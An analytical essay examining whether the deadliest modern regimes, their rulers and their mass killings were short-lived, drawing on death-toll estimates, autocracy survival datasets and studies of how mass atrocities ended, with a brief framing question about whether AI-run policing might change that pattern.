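# Why the most murderous modern regimes were short-lived, and whether AI would change that

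## Which regimes killed most, and how to measure how long they lasted

Several of the most murderous regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia under Pol Pot, came to power on 17 April 1975 and fell to a Vietnamese invasion on 7 January 1979. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years. The Soviet Union outlived Joseph Stalin by almost four decades, but mass terror did not. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within three weeks, as Tikhonov writes in *The End of the Gulag*, the new leaders had dropped the best-known political cases and announced an amnesty. Over the next three months it freed about 1.5 million people, some 60 per cent of everyone in the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. (Political prisoners mostly had to wait. Gulag History's *Dissidents* describes the uprisings of 1953 and 1954 by those whom the amnesty left behind.)

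Historians have long asked why the most murderous modern regimes ended or stopped killing. Advanced AI gives them a new reason to ask, because it might one day do much of the policing and administration that rulers have always needed other people to do, and so remove some of the causes that ended earlier regimes. But "short-lived" can describe a government, a dictator or a campaign of killing, and these often end at different times.

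### What to count, and when to start and stop counting

Mass killing is the deliberate killing of large numbers of civilians, including by starvation and camp conditions, whatever group the victims belong to. Genocide is narrower, because the UN's 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, racial, ethnic or religious group in whole or in part. That leaves out people a government kills for their politics or class. The political scientist Barbara Harff coined the word politicide for such killings and applied it to Cambodia.

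A regime is the group that rules a country and the rules it uses to pick leaders and make policy. A ruler's tenure is the time that person holds power, and a regime can outlast any one ruler. A killing episode is a continuous period in which one perpetrator kills civilians on a large scale, and it can end while both the regime and the ruler remain in power.

The measured length of an episode of mass killing depends on the death threshold used to date it. Researchers at Tufts University, in *Introducing the case studies*, include only episodes since 1945 with at least 50,000 civilian dead. They count from the first year with more than 5,000 deaths to the last such year, provided that the next two years do not exceed that number. Another dataset, of state-sponsored mass killing, requires only 1,000 deaths in total. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass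 Killing Dataset*, complain that some of its cases therefore run for roughly two decades or more, such as Haiti from 1958 to 1986 and South Africa from 1976 to 1994. Their own dataset requires only 25 deaths a year, but the killers must also intend to destroy a particular group or to make its members fear for its survival.

The lower the threshold for annual deaths, the longer a regime's killing appears to last. Even 5,000 deaths a year is a low threshold for the worst regimes. Two to three million people died in Stalin's camps, so nearly every year of his rule probably exceeds it. Descriptions of Soviet killing as short bursts refer only to its peaks.

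### Why the death tolls disagree

Estimates of the Soviet death toll depend heavily on which deaths are counted. Ellman's *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002) estimates that about 3 to 3.5 million people died by shooting, in detention or through deportation from 1921 onwards, excluding famine deaths. The historian Timothy Snyder, in *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* (The New York Review of Books), counts the roughly 3.3 million people who starved in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933 as deliberately killed, because Stalin took their grain knowing that millions would die and then sealed the republic's borders. His total for the Stalin years is about six million civilians deliberately killed, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

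Surviving Soviet records cannot settle how many people the regime killed. According to Rosefielde's *Documented Homicides and Excess Deaths*, secret-police files show a little over a million executions and camp deaths for the 1930s, while population data imply between 4 and 11 million deaths from collectivisation and famine. The files also undercount camp deaths. Ellman found that camp bosses regularly released prisoners who were about to die, which saved food and improved the mortality statistics, and that in 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade his staff to add the deaths of released prisoners to the total. For the Great Terror of 1937–38, the files list 682,000 people shot, while Ellman estimates 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths from all forms of repression.

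Famine accounts for nearly the whole death toll of Mao Zedong's rule in China. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive from 1958 to collectivise farming and multiply output, in which officials requisitioned grain on the basis of invented harvest figures. The journalist Ian Johnson, in ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*, reports serious estimates of famine deaths from the mid-20 millions to 45 million, against perhaps 2 to 5 million for the Cultural Revolution and all the other campaigns together. Johnson thinks Mao's conduct was closer to manslaughter than to Hitler's kind of murder, but notes that Mao learned of the starvation early, purged the colleagues who objected in 1959, and pressed on. Officials beat to death people they suspected of hiding grain. Continuing to take food from people known to be starving seems deliberate enough to count as mass killing, though a reader who disagrees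 would count only the 2 to 5 million.

Nazi killing is the best documented of all, but its total still varies by millions depending on which groups are counted. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* lists six million Jews, around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles and several smaller groups, for a total of roughly 12 million. An earlier table, *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, also had a line for some seven million Soviet civilians. Of these, 1.3 million were Jews already counted in the six million, so the line adds about 5.7 million to the total.

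Where a regime kept no usable records, demographers work backwards from the population. They estimate how many people were alive at the start and at the end, and treat as excess deaths whatever births, migration and normal mortality cannot explain:

excess deaths = starting population − final population + births − expected deaths + arrivals − departures

Every term on the right is an estimate. Cambodia had a census in 1962 and no other until 1998, so Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, projected the population forward from the first and backward from the second. He gave each of 47 uncertain quantities a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times. The median result was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of everyone who lived under the regime, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million. To separate violence from hunger and disease, he compared the ages and sexes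 of the dead with the pattern that hunger and disease normally produce. About 1.09 million deaths, four-fifths of them male, did not fit that pattern. Demographers working for the tribunal that tried the surviving leaders reached similar estimates of 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, 0.8 to 1.3 million of them violent (Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results*, 2010). The figure of 3.3 million from the government that Vietnam installed is almost certainly too high, because its officials added up household reports without removing duplicates.

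Most of the largest totals in circulation trace back to the political scientist R. J. Rummel. *Death by Government* (Rummel 1994) counts what he called democide, meaning any intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, including deaths from reckless neglect in camps and some famines. From almost 8,200 published estimates, he worked out a low, a high and a "most probable" middle figure for each case. His total was 169 million dead between 1900 and 1987, including 62 million killed by the Soviet Union.

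Specialists have criticized Rummel's estimates. Harff wrote in a 1996 review that they almost always leaned towards the highest guesses, though she later credited Rummel with reporting ranges and defended global counting against country experts who expect too much precision. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, examined the Yugoslav case and found that the estimates rested largely on hearsay and partisan authors. He also disputed the method's assumption that exaggerations and underestimates cancel out. They need not, because a guess cannot fall below zero but can exceed the true number by any amount.

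The size of Rummel's errors varies by regime. His two million for Cambodia is well within Heuveline's interval, but his 21 million for Nazi Germany is nearly double Snyder's figure, and his 43 million for Stalin is five to seven times Snyder's. He published his Soviet volume in 1990, before the archives opened. For China, his 1994 figure of 35 million is close to Johnson's total of about 42 million, but the two mostly cover different deaths, because Rummel left out the Great Leap famine and Johnson's total is almost entirely famine. Rummel later decided that the famine had been intentional and raised his figure for Mao to 77 million, which Johnson dismisses as wildly above any other historian's.

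### Ten regimes compared

Each share below is the number of deaths divided by the population at the time. A "common estimate" is a widely cited round figure with no authoritative count behind it. Rummel's death tolls for Uganda and North Korea are probably too high, given his record elsewhere, and he classed North Korea only as a "suspected" case.

| Regime | Deaths | Share of population | Regime in power | Ruler in power | Heaviest killing | How the killing and the regime ended |
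|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist China | 25–45 million in the famine, 2–5 million in other campaigns (Johnson) | About 4–8% | 1949 to today | Mao, 1949–76 | 1959–61 | Leaders abandoned the Great Leap; later campaigns ended with Mao's death; the party still rules |
| Nazi Germany | 11–12 million (Snyder) | About 1% of Germans; most victims were foreign | 1933–45 | Hitler, 1933–45 | 1941–45 | Allied armies conquered Germany |
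| Soviet Union | 6–9 million under Stalin (Snyder) | About 3–5% | 1917–91 | Stalin, 1929–53 | 1930–33 and 1937–38 | Stalin halted the Great Terror; his successors shrank the camps; the state broke up in 1991 |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1.2–2.8 million (Heuveline) | About 21% | 1975–79 | Pol Pot, 1975–79 | 1975–79 | Vietnam invaded |
| North Korea | Up to 1.7 million, 1948–87 (Rummel) | Up to 10% | 1948 to today | Kim Il-sung, 1948–94, then his son and grandson | Unclear | The regime is still in power |
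| Rwanda | 500,000–800,000 (common estimate) | About 7–11% | 1973–94; interim government, April–July 1994 | Interim president Sindikubwabo, April–July 1994 | 7 April to mid-July 1994 | A rebel army won the civil war |
| Suharto's Indonesia | About 500,000 in 1965–66; 150,000 in East Timor, 1975–87 (Rummel) | Under 1%; roughly a fifth in East Timor | 1966–98 | Suharto, 1966–98 | 1965–66 | The army had destroyed the communist party; Suharto resigned in 1998 amid an economic crisis |
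| Ethiopia under the Derg, a military junta | Tens of thousands to 500,000 in the Red Terror (common estimate), famine excluded | Up to 1.5% | 1974–91 | Mengistu, 1977–91 | 1976–78 | The junta had crushed its urban rivals; rebels took the capital in 1991 |
| Amin's Uganda | Up to 300,000 (Rummel) | Up to 2.6% | 1971–79 | Amin, 1971–79 | Spread over the regime | Tanzania invaded |
| Macías's Equatorial Guinea | 20,000–50,000 (common estimate) | About 7–17% | 1968–79 | Macías, 1968–79 | Spread over the regime | Macías's nephew seized power; the family kept it |

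Which of these regimes was the most murderous depends on the measure. Mao's China caused the most deaths, or Nazi Germany did if the Great Leap famine is excluded. The Khmer Rouge killed the largest share of its country's population, and Equatorial Guinea's regime may well have killed a larger share than the Soviet Union's. The killing was fastest in Rwanda, which lost perhaps a tenth of its people in a hundred days. At the Khmer Rouge's average pace, that would have taken nearly two years.

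Annual killing rates can make short-lived regimes look more murderous than long-lived ones. Rummel ranked regimes by the percentage of their own citizens that they killed per year in power. The top six all lasted under ten years, and five of them under five, but dividing by years in power pushes short-lived regimes up the ranking. Had the Khmer Rouge killed the same people and then ruled without further killing until 2015, its rate would have fallen from about 8 per cent a year to under 1, and it would have dropped from first place to fifth. The Soviet Union, with 71 years in his data, stands eighth partly because most of those years were much less deadly than the 1930s. His list also leaves out regimes that lasted less than a year and countries with fewer than 750,000 people, so cases like Rwanda or Equatorial Guinea could never appear on it.

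Without that artefact, the claim that murderous regimes are short-lived looks weak. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years and Suharto's 32. China's and North Korea's have each passed 75 and still exist. Statisticians call such cases censored, because we know only that their full length will exceed what we have seen so far. The claim is no stronger for individual rulers, since Stalin, Mao, Suharto and Kim Il-sung each held power for more than two decades, and all but Suharto died in office.

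The claim that the most murderous regimes were short-lived holds up much better for the killing than for the regimes. The peaks of killing in Germany, the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Rwanda, Indonesia and Ethiopia each lasted about four years or less. In four of those seven countries, the regime was still in power a decade after the first peak. But the ten cases here are notorious ones, not a random sample, so they can more easily refute a rule about regimes than establish one about killing episodes.

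There are four main candidates for what brought the brevity about, where it was real:

- War: a foreign or rebel army destroyed the regime, as in Germany, Cambodia, Uganda and Rwanda.
- Overreach: the regime pursued aims beyond its means and so brought on its own defeat or crisis. It often comes before war, since Hitler, Pol Pot and Amin all attacked the neighbours whose armies later overthrew them.
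- The ruler's death: the killing had depended on one person, and the successors did not want to go on with it, as in the Soviet Union after 1953.
- Internal moderation: the ruler or his successors cut the killing while the regime kept power, as Stalin himself did in 1938.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in a 2005 Econlib post, while drafting a chapter about the risk of a stable totalitarian world, whether the short duration of these regimes was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, a future regime with better tools would run into the same trouble. But if Hitler lost because of particular decisions, and Soviet terror eased because Stalin had a stroke in March 1953, the record is much less reassuring about a regime that makes different decisions or does not depend on one leader.

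## How long autocratic regimes and their rulers last

Whether four or twelve years is short for a dictatorship depends on how long dictatorships normally last. Political scientists have measured this fairly well for the decades since the Second World War. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) is the usual starting point. It lists every autocratic regime that held power between 1946 and 2010 in a country with more than a million people, 280 in total.

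### Where a regime begins and ends

In this dataset a regime begins when someone takes power by undemocratic means, when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition, or when the army bars a major party from an election. It ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the ruling group and a different group takes over, or when the ruling group changes who can become leader.

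A regime ends when the group in charge changes. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, the regime continued under Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle. By contrast, military men ran Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes there, because power passed from a general with civilian allies to a junta of top commanders, and then to a colonel who ruled with his own faction.

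A country can also remain autocratic through several regimes. Cambodia appears four times in the list: 1953–70, 1970–75, 1975–79 and 1979 onwards. The Khmer Rouge lasted less than four years, but Cambodians lived under one autocracy or another before, during and after. Researchers call an unbroken run like this an autocratic spell. On one widely used measure the median spell lasts 28 years, while the median regime lasts 14. (Half of all cases are longer than the median and half are shorter.)

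Eight of the ten murderous regimes compared earlier are in the data. Nazi Germany is missing because it fell too early, and Equatorial Guinea because it has too few people. Geddes and colleagues treat Rwanda's interim government, which carried out the 1994 genocide, as the last months of the regime that had ruled since 1973. In their data, the fastest killing of the ten therefore came at the end of a 21-year-old regime.

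How long regimes last also depends on how large a change researchers require before they count a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use almost the same definition as Geddes and colleagues but count smaller changes. Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocracies and 207 democratic periods, while Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes in the same countries and years, nearly twice as many. Geddes and colleagues count Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as a single regime, from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, and also count the eleven weeks between the Shah's flight and the declaration of the Islamic Republic as a regime. On a count like theirs, the typical regime would last about half as long, and the Khmer Rouge's short rule would look less unusual.

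### The chance of falling in any one year

By the end of 2010, 223 of the 280 regimes had ended and 57 were still in power (the censored cases). Averaging the lifespans of only the regimes that had ended would make autocracy look more fragile than it is, because many of the longest-lived regimes, such as China's, would be missing. The standard solution is to use the hazard rate, the chance that a regime in power at the start of a year ends during that year.

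The calculation is short. The 280 regimes contribute 4,587 country-years to the data. Divide the 223 endings by that number and the result is 0.049, so an autocracy had on average a 4.9 per cent chance of ending in any given year. A regime still in power adds its years to the total, and nobody has to guess when it will fall. If the chance were the same every year, then:

share of regimes still standing after *t* years = (1 − 0.049)^*t*

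If 4.9 per cent of regimes fall each year, then of 1,000 that start together, about 49 fall in the first year and about 46 of the remaining 951 fall in the second. After four years 18 per cent have fallen, and after 12 years 45 per cent. Half have fallen after 14 years, which matches the median duration that Geddes and colleagues found.

With a median duration of 14 years and a constant yearly risk of ending, about 4.9 per cent of surviving regimes end each year and the mean duration is about 20 years. The mean is well above the median because a minority of regimes last very long. Dividing one by 14 would give the yearly rate only if 14 were the mean. The result, 7 per cent, is too high and would mean that 58 per cent of regimes end within twelve years.

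The rate differs enormously between types of autocracy. Royal families lose power in about 2 per cent of years. Regimes in which the officer corps governs collectively lose it in about 13 per cent. Applying the same formula to each gives:

| Type of regime | Yearly chance of ending | Gone within 4 years | Gone within 12 years | Still standing after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchies | About 2% | 8% | 22% | 55% |
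| All autocracies | 4.9% | 18% | 45% | 22% |
| Military regimes | About 13% | 43% | 81% | 2% |

So between one in six and one in five autocracies would end about as quickly as the Khmer Rouge did, even without mass killing. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, which is close to the middle of the range. Amin's Uganda lasted eight, the median for regimes that Geddes and colleagues class as personalist, meaning that one man controls policy and appointments and neither a party nor the army can constrain him. As a group, the most notorious killers do not look short-lived. Of the other seven regimes in the earlier table, Equatorial Guinea's lasted eleven years and the remaining six lasted more than 14, four of them more than 30.

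A constant hazard rate is a simplification. Weak regimes probably fall early and leave sturdier ones behind, so the true rate is likely to be higher at first and lower later. That would make an early end even more common than the table suggests.

According to *all_gwf_periods*, a guide to the same data, military coups ended 77 of the 223 regimes, about a third. Popular uprisings ended 38 and insurgents 17. Incumbents lost an election in 28 cases, and in 31 more an opponent won an election in which no incumbent ran. The other 32 endings include foreign invasions and cases where insiders changed the rules. Outright foreign conquest is rare. Geddes and colleagues name only the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 as regimes that foreign occupation alone brought down, though foreign troops helped domestic opponents in other cases.

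Most of the regimes, 125 of 223, also ended without any deaths, and the final events killed more than 1,000 people in only 28 cases.

### Revolutionary regimes last far longer

Revolutionary autocracies, a small group that includes several of the most murderous regimes, outlive nearly all the others. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) extended the Geddes list back to 1900, for a total of 355 autocracies. They count only 20 as revolutionary, meaning that the regime arose from the violent overthrow of the old state from below and then forced through radical social change. Nazi Germany is not among them, because Hitler took office through existing institutions with the backing of state officials. Neither is Ethiopia's Derg, because its officers made their revolution from inside the state.

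Seventy-one per cent of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others. If the risk was constant over those thirty years, revolutionary regimes had about a 1.1 per cent chance of ending each year, and the others about 5.4 per cent. The gap remains when Levitsky and Way control for national wealth, economic growth, oil, and whether a party, an army, a monarch or one man ruled. They trace it to the wars that revolutions provoke, which destroy some new regimes and strengthen the survivors.

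The estimate of 71 per cent allows for regimes that were still in power when the data ended in 2015. It covers 18 of the 20 cases, leaving out the revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which collapsed within months and so do not count as regimes under the Geddes rules. Four of the 18 (Cambodia, Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Bolivia) had fallen by their twelfth year, so 14 got past that point. The regimes in Rwanda and Eritrea were only 21 and 22 years old in 2015, so the calculation drops them at those ages and counts them as neither successes nor failures. Of the remaining 12, Guinea-Bissau's fell at 25, so 11 of the 12 got past that age. Multiplying 14/18 by 11/12 gives 71 per cent.

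Putting Finland and Hungary back would lower the figure to 64 per cent. That matters little when the gap is 71 to 19, and the comparison group also leaves out governments that collapsed within a year. But it shows how much a couple of cases can change a percentage when there are only 20 in all. The same list also supports the suspicion that the hazard rate falls with age. Counting Finland and Hungary, seven revolutionary regimes ended before their thirtieth year, six of them by the twelfth.

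Levitsky and Way's list of revolutionary regimes includes both the Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge. They note that such regimes were responsible for the Ukrainian famine, Stalin's Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward and the Cambodian genocide. Yet revolutionary regimes are also among the most durable known. By their numbers, the long-lived Soviet and Chinese regimes are typical and Cambodia's is the exception, which is evidence against the view that extreme regimes collapse quickly.

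### How long rulers last, and what happens when they die

Dictators last about half as long as their regimes. Geddes and colleagues estimate that rulers lose power after about seven years on average. They exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions when they calculate how often rulers fall. In a military regime, the ruler has a 16 to 20 per cent chance of losing power each year, while the regime has a 13 per cent chance of ending. The dictatorship survives the dictator's fall in about half of all cases.

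Personalist regimes, unlike other autocracies, tend to fall with their rulers. After leaving power, 69 per cent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of the leaders of party regimes. Personalist rulers therefore have little reason to negotiate, and more than 80 per cent of their regimes end through some form of coercion. Geddes (2014), in *Military Rule*, similarly writes that military strongmen fall to insurgency, uprising or invasion more often than juntas or civilian dictators do.

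By the standard of seven years, only Pol Pot and Sindikubwabo among the rulers in the earlier table fell short.

When a ruler dies in office, the regime usually carries on. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and concluded that, unlike most changes of leader, a death in office does not open an opportunity for regime change. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87 per cent of those cases, compared with 43 per cent after all other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention (Michigan State University, *When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016).

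The contrast between 87 and 43 is less informative than it looks. Rebels and invaders usually want to bring down the regime along with the ruler, so regimes often fall when they succeed. Rulers who die in office are also a select group. The two authors note that a dictator who lasts until his natural death must have kept his followers loyal, and those followers have good reason to agree on a successor who will protect their privileges.

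It is fairer to compare regimes whose ruler has just died with autocracies in an ordinary year. About 5 per cent of autocracies fall in any year, so roughly 5 to 10 per cent would have fallen anyway in the one to two years that the study covers after each death. After a ruler's death 13 per cent fell, or about ten regimes out of 79. With so few cases, the difference could mean a small extra danger or none. A ruler's death is clearly less of a crisis than many people expect, but it doesn't make a regime more stable either.

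More importantly for mass killing, these figures measure only whether the regime survived. The regimes of Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung all outlived them. The Soviet regime counts as continuous through 1953, although an amnesty that year freed most of the Gulag's prisoners.

There is some evidence that the Soviet pattern is common in a milder form. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied the 123 non-monarchical autocracies that held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. A year after a ruler of twenty years or more left power, for any reason, the same regime was still in place in 45 per cent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 per cent and a democracy in 24 per cent. But repression tended to ease in the five years after the ruler left, most of all after long personalist rule.

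Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that some of the later improvement may simply be a return to normal, because repression tends to climb towards the end of a long reign. They also find that repression rose most under the rulers who went on to die in office, presumably because the elite agreed to use it. Waiting for an old dictator to die can therefore mean waiting through his worst years, and it can take a long time. Since 1992, the typical dictator who had reached 65 and ruled for at least 20 years ended up ruling for 30. Death in office was the most common way for rulers of 20 years or more to lose power, at 31 per cent, followed by revolt at 24 per cent. Only 10 per cent fell to coups, which fits the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that insiders become less likely to remove a dictator the longer he has been in office.

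None of this shows what would have happened if the ruler had lived. To investigate that, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed national leaders with attempts that failed, using cases from 1875 to 2004, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Once an assassin has fired a shot or set off a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader dies, so countries where the attempt succeeded should otherwise resemble those where it failed. Jones and Olken found that autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful assassination than after a failed one, but they found no such difference in democracies.

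Jones and Olken's result is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's. Assassins usually strike rulers who have active enemies, often when the succession is unsettled, whereas rulers who die naturally tend to be old, and their followers have had time to prepare. Most autocracies also stay as they were despite the 13-point difference. But the result does show that individual rulers affect how a country's institutions develop, and that chance can decide whether a dictatorship opens up. Jones and Olken could not test whether killing a mass murderer stops the murder, because only 59 of the leaders in their data died, and few of those were killing civilians on a large scale.

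### Whether mass killing shortens a regime's life

None of these datasets records how many people a regime killed. Geddes and colleagues count the deaths in the events that bring a regime down, but not those it causes while in power. Testing whether murderous regimes fall sooner than others requires combining survival data with a list of mass killers, and the result depends heavily on the list.

The ten regimes in the earlier table have been in power for a total of about 334 years, and eight of them have ended. That is a hazard rate of 2.4 per cent a year, half the average for autocracies. The rate is this low only because of China, North Korea and the Soviet Union. The other seven regimes all ended, after a total of 105 years in power, which is a rate of 6.7 per cent a year and above the average. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that mass murder prolongs a regime's life.

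The way people choose such cases adds further distortions. A regime that lasts seventy years has many more chances to commit an atrocity than one that lasts four, so a list of the worst killers will tend to favour long-lived regimes. But defeated regimes lose control of their archives, while a surviving regime can hide enough to stay off the list. Historians know far more about Nazi crimes than about North Korean ones.

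A complete list drawn up by a fixed rule avoids some of these problems. Van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020) lists every leader since 1945 who began indiscriminate killing of at least 10,000 civilians a year. In 19 of the 31 cases, the aim was to deprive guerrillas of civilian support. The other 12 took place outside the areas where guerrillas operated, and are closer to what people usually mean by the crimes of a murderous regime. The table shows what happened to the ten rulers responsible for those 12 cases. The regime dates come from Geddes and colleagues, except for Sudan's, because that regime lasted beyond the period their data cover.

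| Ruler | Killing began | Ruler lost power | How | Regime ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, China | 1949, 1958 and 1966 | 1976 | Died in office | Still in power |
| Kayibanda, Rwanda | 1963 | 1973 | Coup | 1973 |
| Suharto, Indonesia | 1965 | 1998 | Resigned in an economic crisis | 1999 |
| Gowon, Nigeria | 1966 | 1975 | Coup | 1979 |
| Amin, Uganda | 1971 | 1979 | Foreign invasion | 1979 |
| Micombero, Burundi | 1972 | 1976 | Coup | 1987 |
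| Pol Pot, Cambodia | 1975 | 1979 | Foreign invasion | 1979 |
| Milošević, Serbia | 1991 | 2000 | Lost an election, then mass protest | 2000 |
| Sindikubwabo, Rwanda | 1994 | 1994 | Rebel victory | 1994 |
| al-Bashir, Sudan | 2002 | 2019 | Coup after mass protest | 2019 |

Seven of the ten stayed in power for at least eight years after the killing began, which is longer than the average autocrat's whole tenure. Three lost power within five years. Among the 396 leaders whom van der Maat assembled to compare what happened to them, 105 lost power by force within five years, or 27 per cent. Three out of ten is about the same. So on the best list available, starting a mass killing neither doomed a ruler nor made him safe, at least as far as ten cases can show. (The list is not beyond dispute. It omits Ethiopia's Red Terror, which belongs on it if the higher death tolls are right.)

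A harder problem, which even a perfect list would not solve, is that rulers do not start mass killings at random. Van der Maat argues that they often start them because rivals inside the regime threaten them. The killing gives the ruler armed militias with a stake in his survival, and it forces local officials to show whose side they are on, so that he can purge the disloyal. His evidence is that mass killing outside guerrilla zones began in 2.1 per cent of the country-years that followed coups, attempted coups or rumours of them, and in only 0.26 per cent of the others. This eightfold difference rests on six mass killings in each group.

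If he is right, rulers who start mass killings are already in unusual danger, so if they last as long as the average autocrat, the killing may have helped them survive. Uzonyi (2022), in *Leader Tenure, Genocide, and Politicide During Civil War*, argues instead that long-serving rulers are more likely to turn to genocide or politicide because they have less room to offer rebels credible concessions. Those rulers are already secure against their own insiders, so the killing would not explain their long survival. Both accounts could be true of different rulers, and a simple comparison of survival times cannot distinguish between them.

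Rulers may also need less violence to keep their followers in line than is often assumed. Baturo and Olar (2026) measured how often autocrats dismissed and reshuffled senior officials, including members of communist Politburos, and concluded that staying in power depends more on this routine management than most accounts of dictatorship suggest. Perhaps most autocrats can stay in power without terror, and those who kill on a large scale do so because ordinary methods have failed or because they want something other than to stay in power.

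The mass killers do stand out in how they fell. Of van der Maat's 396 leaders, 97 lost power within five years to people inside the regime and only 8 to rebels or foreign armies. Of the ten in the table, one fell to insiders in that time and two to outside armies. Amin also fell to an outside army, after ruling four years longer than Pol Pot. Of the eight regimes in the first section that have ended, foreign or rebel armies destroyed five. Among autocracies in general, insurgents caused 17 of 223 endings, and even if all 32 unlisted endings were invasions, armed defeat would explain at most 22 per cent.

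This is roughly what van der Maat's argument implies. Killing can break a ruler's rivals at home, but it also creates refugees and armed resistance and gives neighbours a reason to intervene. In *Why Autocrats Kill*, written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he notes that the organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed only two weeks to purge their Hutu rivals and capture the whole state. Three months later they had lost it to the Tutsi rebels.

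## How mass killings have ended since 1945

*How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) provides the fullest evidence on how long mass killings last, as distinct from how long the regimes behind them last. It covers 43 episodes since 1945 in which at least 50,000 civilians died, and describes how each one ended. The killers were mostly governments and their armies, but they also included rebel groups and colonial powers.

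Conley and Hazlett date the episodes using a threshold of 5,000 civilian deaths a year, as do the Tufts University case studies, which are part of the same project. A new episode begins if a different perpetrator kills more than that number within two years of an episode's end.

### Three kinds of ending

A killing ends "as planned" when the perpetrators achieve their aims, often by eliminating a group they saw as a threat. It ends by defeat when others, usually a rebel or foreign army, stop them from achieving those aims. In a "strategic shift", the perpetrators keep their power and pursue the same aims without mass killing. They may have found killing too burdensome or ineffective, or moderates among them may have gained influence.

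| How the killing ended | Episodes | Average length | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 (37%) | 3.9 years | Indonesia 1965–66, Burundi 1972 |
| Strategic shift | 16 (37%) | 7.3 years (average for shifts and defeats together) | Burundi 1993–2000 |
| Defeat | 11 (26%) | 7.3 years (average for shifts and defeats together) | Cambodia 1975–79 |

*New Dataset and Typology*, a summary by the World Peace Foundation, the research institute where Conley works, gives the average lengths. Weighted by the number of episodes, they average about six years across all 43.

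In 32 of the 43 episodes, nobody defeated the killers. Eight of the ten notorious regimes compared earlier have ended, however, and foreign or rebel armies destroyed five of them. These figures are compatible because a regime can end a mass killing undefeated and lose a war years later. Ethiopia's Derg, for example, ended the Red Terror after crushing its urban opponents, and rebels overthrew it thirteen years later.

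Foreign armies rarely end mass killings. Conley and Hazlett attribute only four endings mainly to armed foreign intervention, and three of those involved regime change. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia is the best known. Conley and Hazlett found no case in which a neutral peacekeeping mission ended the killing. Most defeated perpetrators lost to domestic opponents, according to the World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*.

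Bellamy's earlier study, *When states go bad* (2015), covered only killings by states and reached a similar result. About half of these killings ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had accomplished their goals. If "usually" means anything from just over half to nearly all, between a quarter and a half of the killings ended because the perpetrators had succeeded, and Conley and Hazlett's 37 per cent is in the middle of that range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate samples, because both studies cover many of the same killings.

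Bellamy concludes that arming rebels can lead to a long civil war with further atrocities, whereas negotiating to protect a murderous government's core interests may save lives even if it feels immoral.

### Short because the killers succeeded

These figures suggest a fifth reason that mass killings were short, besides war, overreach, the ruler's death and internal moderation. More than a third of the episodes ended because the killers had finished, and these were the shortest on average.

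In April 1972 Hutu insurgents in Burundi killed up to 3,000 people, most of them Tutsi, and the Tutsi-dominated army responded by slaughtering Hutu across the country. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Burundi*, about 100,000 people died, and by August almost every educated Hutu was dead or in exile. The government then lifted its emergency decrees and sent ministers around the country to preach unity. Burundi had no killing on that scale for the next sixteen years, and the Hutu lived as second-class citizens.

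In 1972, when its opponents were weak, Burundi's army took about four months to finish its mass killing of Hutu. In October 1993 it assassinated a newly elected Hutu president and again killed thousands of Hutu, but this time Hutu rebels were strong enough to hold territory, and the army could not defeat them. The killing continued until 2000, and some 150,000 civilians died. It ended after peace talks in which foreign governments pressed both sides to settle.

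An episode can end in defeat or a change of strategy only if the killers have not already finished, so those two groups exclude the killers' quick successes and tend to contain longer episodes. The gap between 3.9 and 7.3 years therefore does not mean that resistance or foreign pressure prolongs killing. The lengths are also imprecise because the dataset records only years. Indonesia's killing, for example, took about six months but falls in two calendar years.

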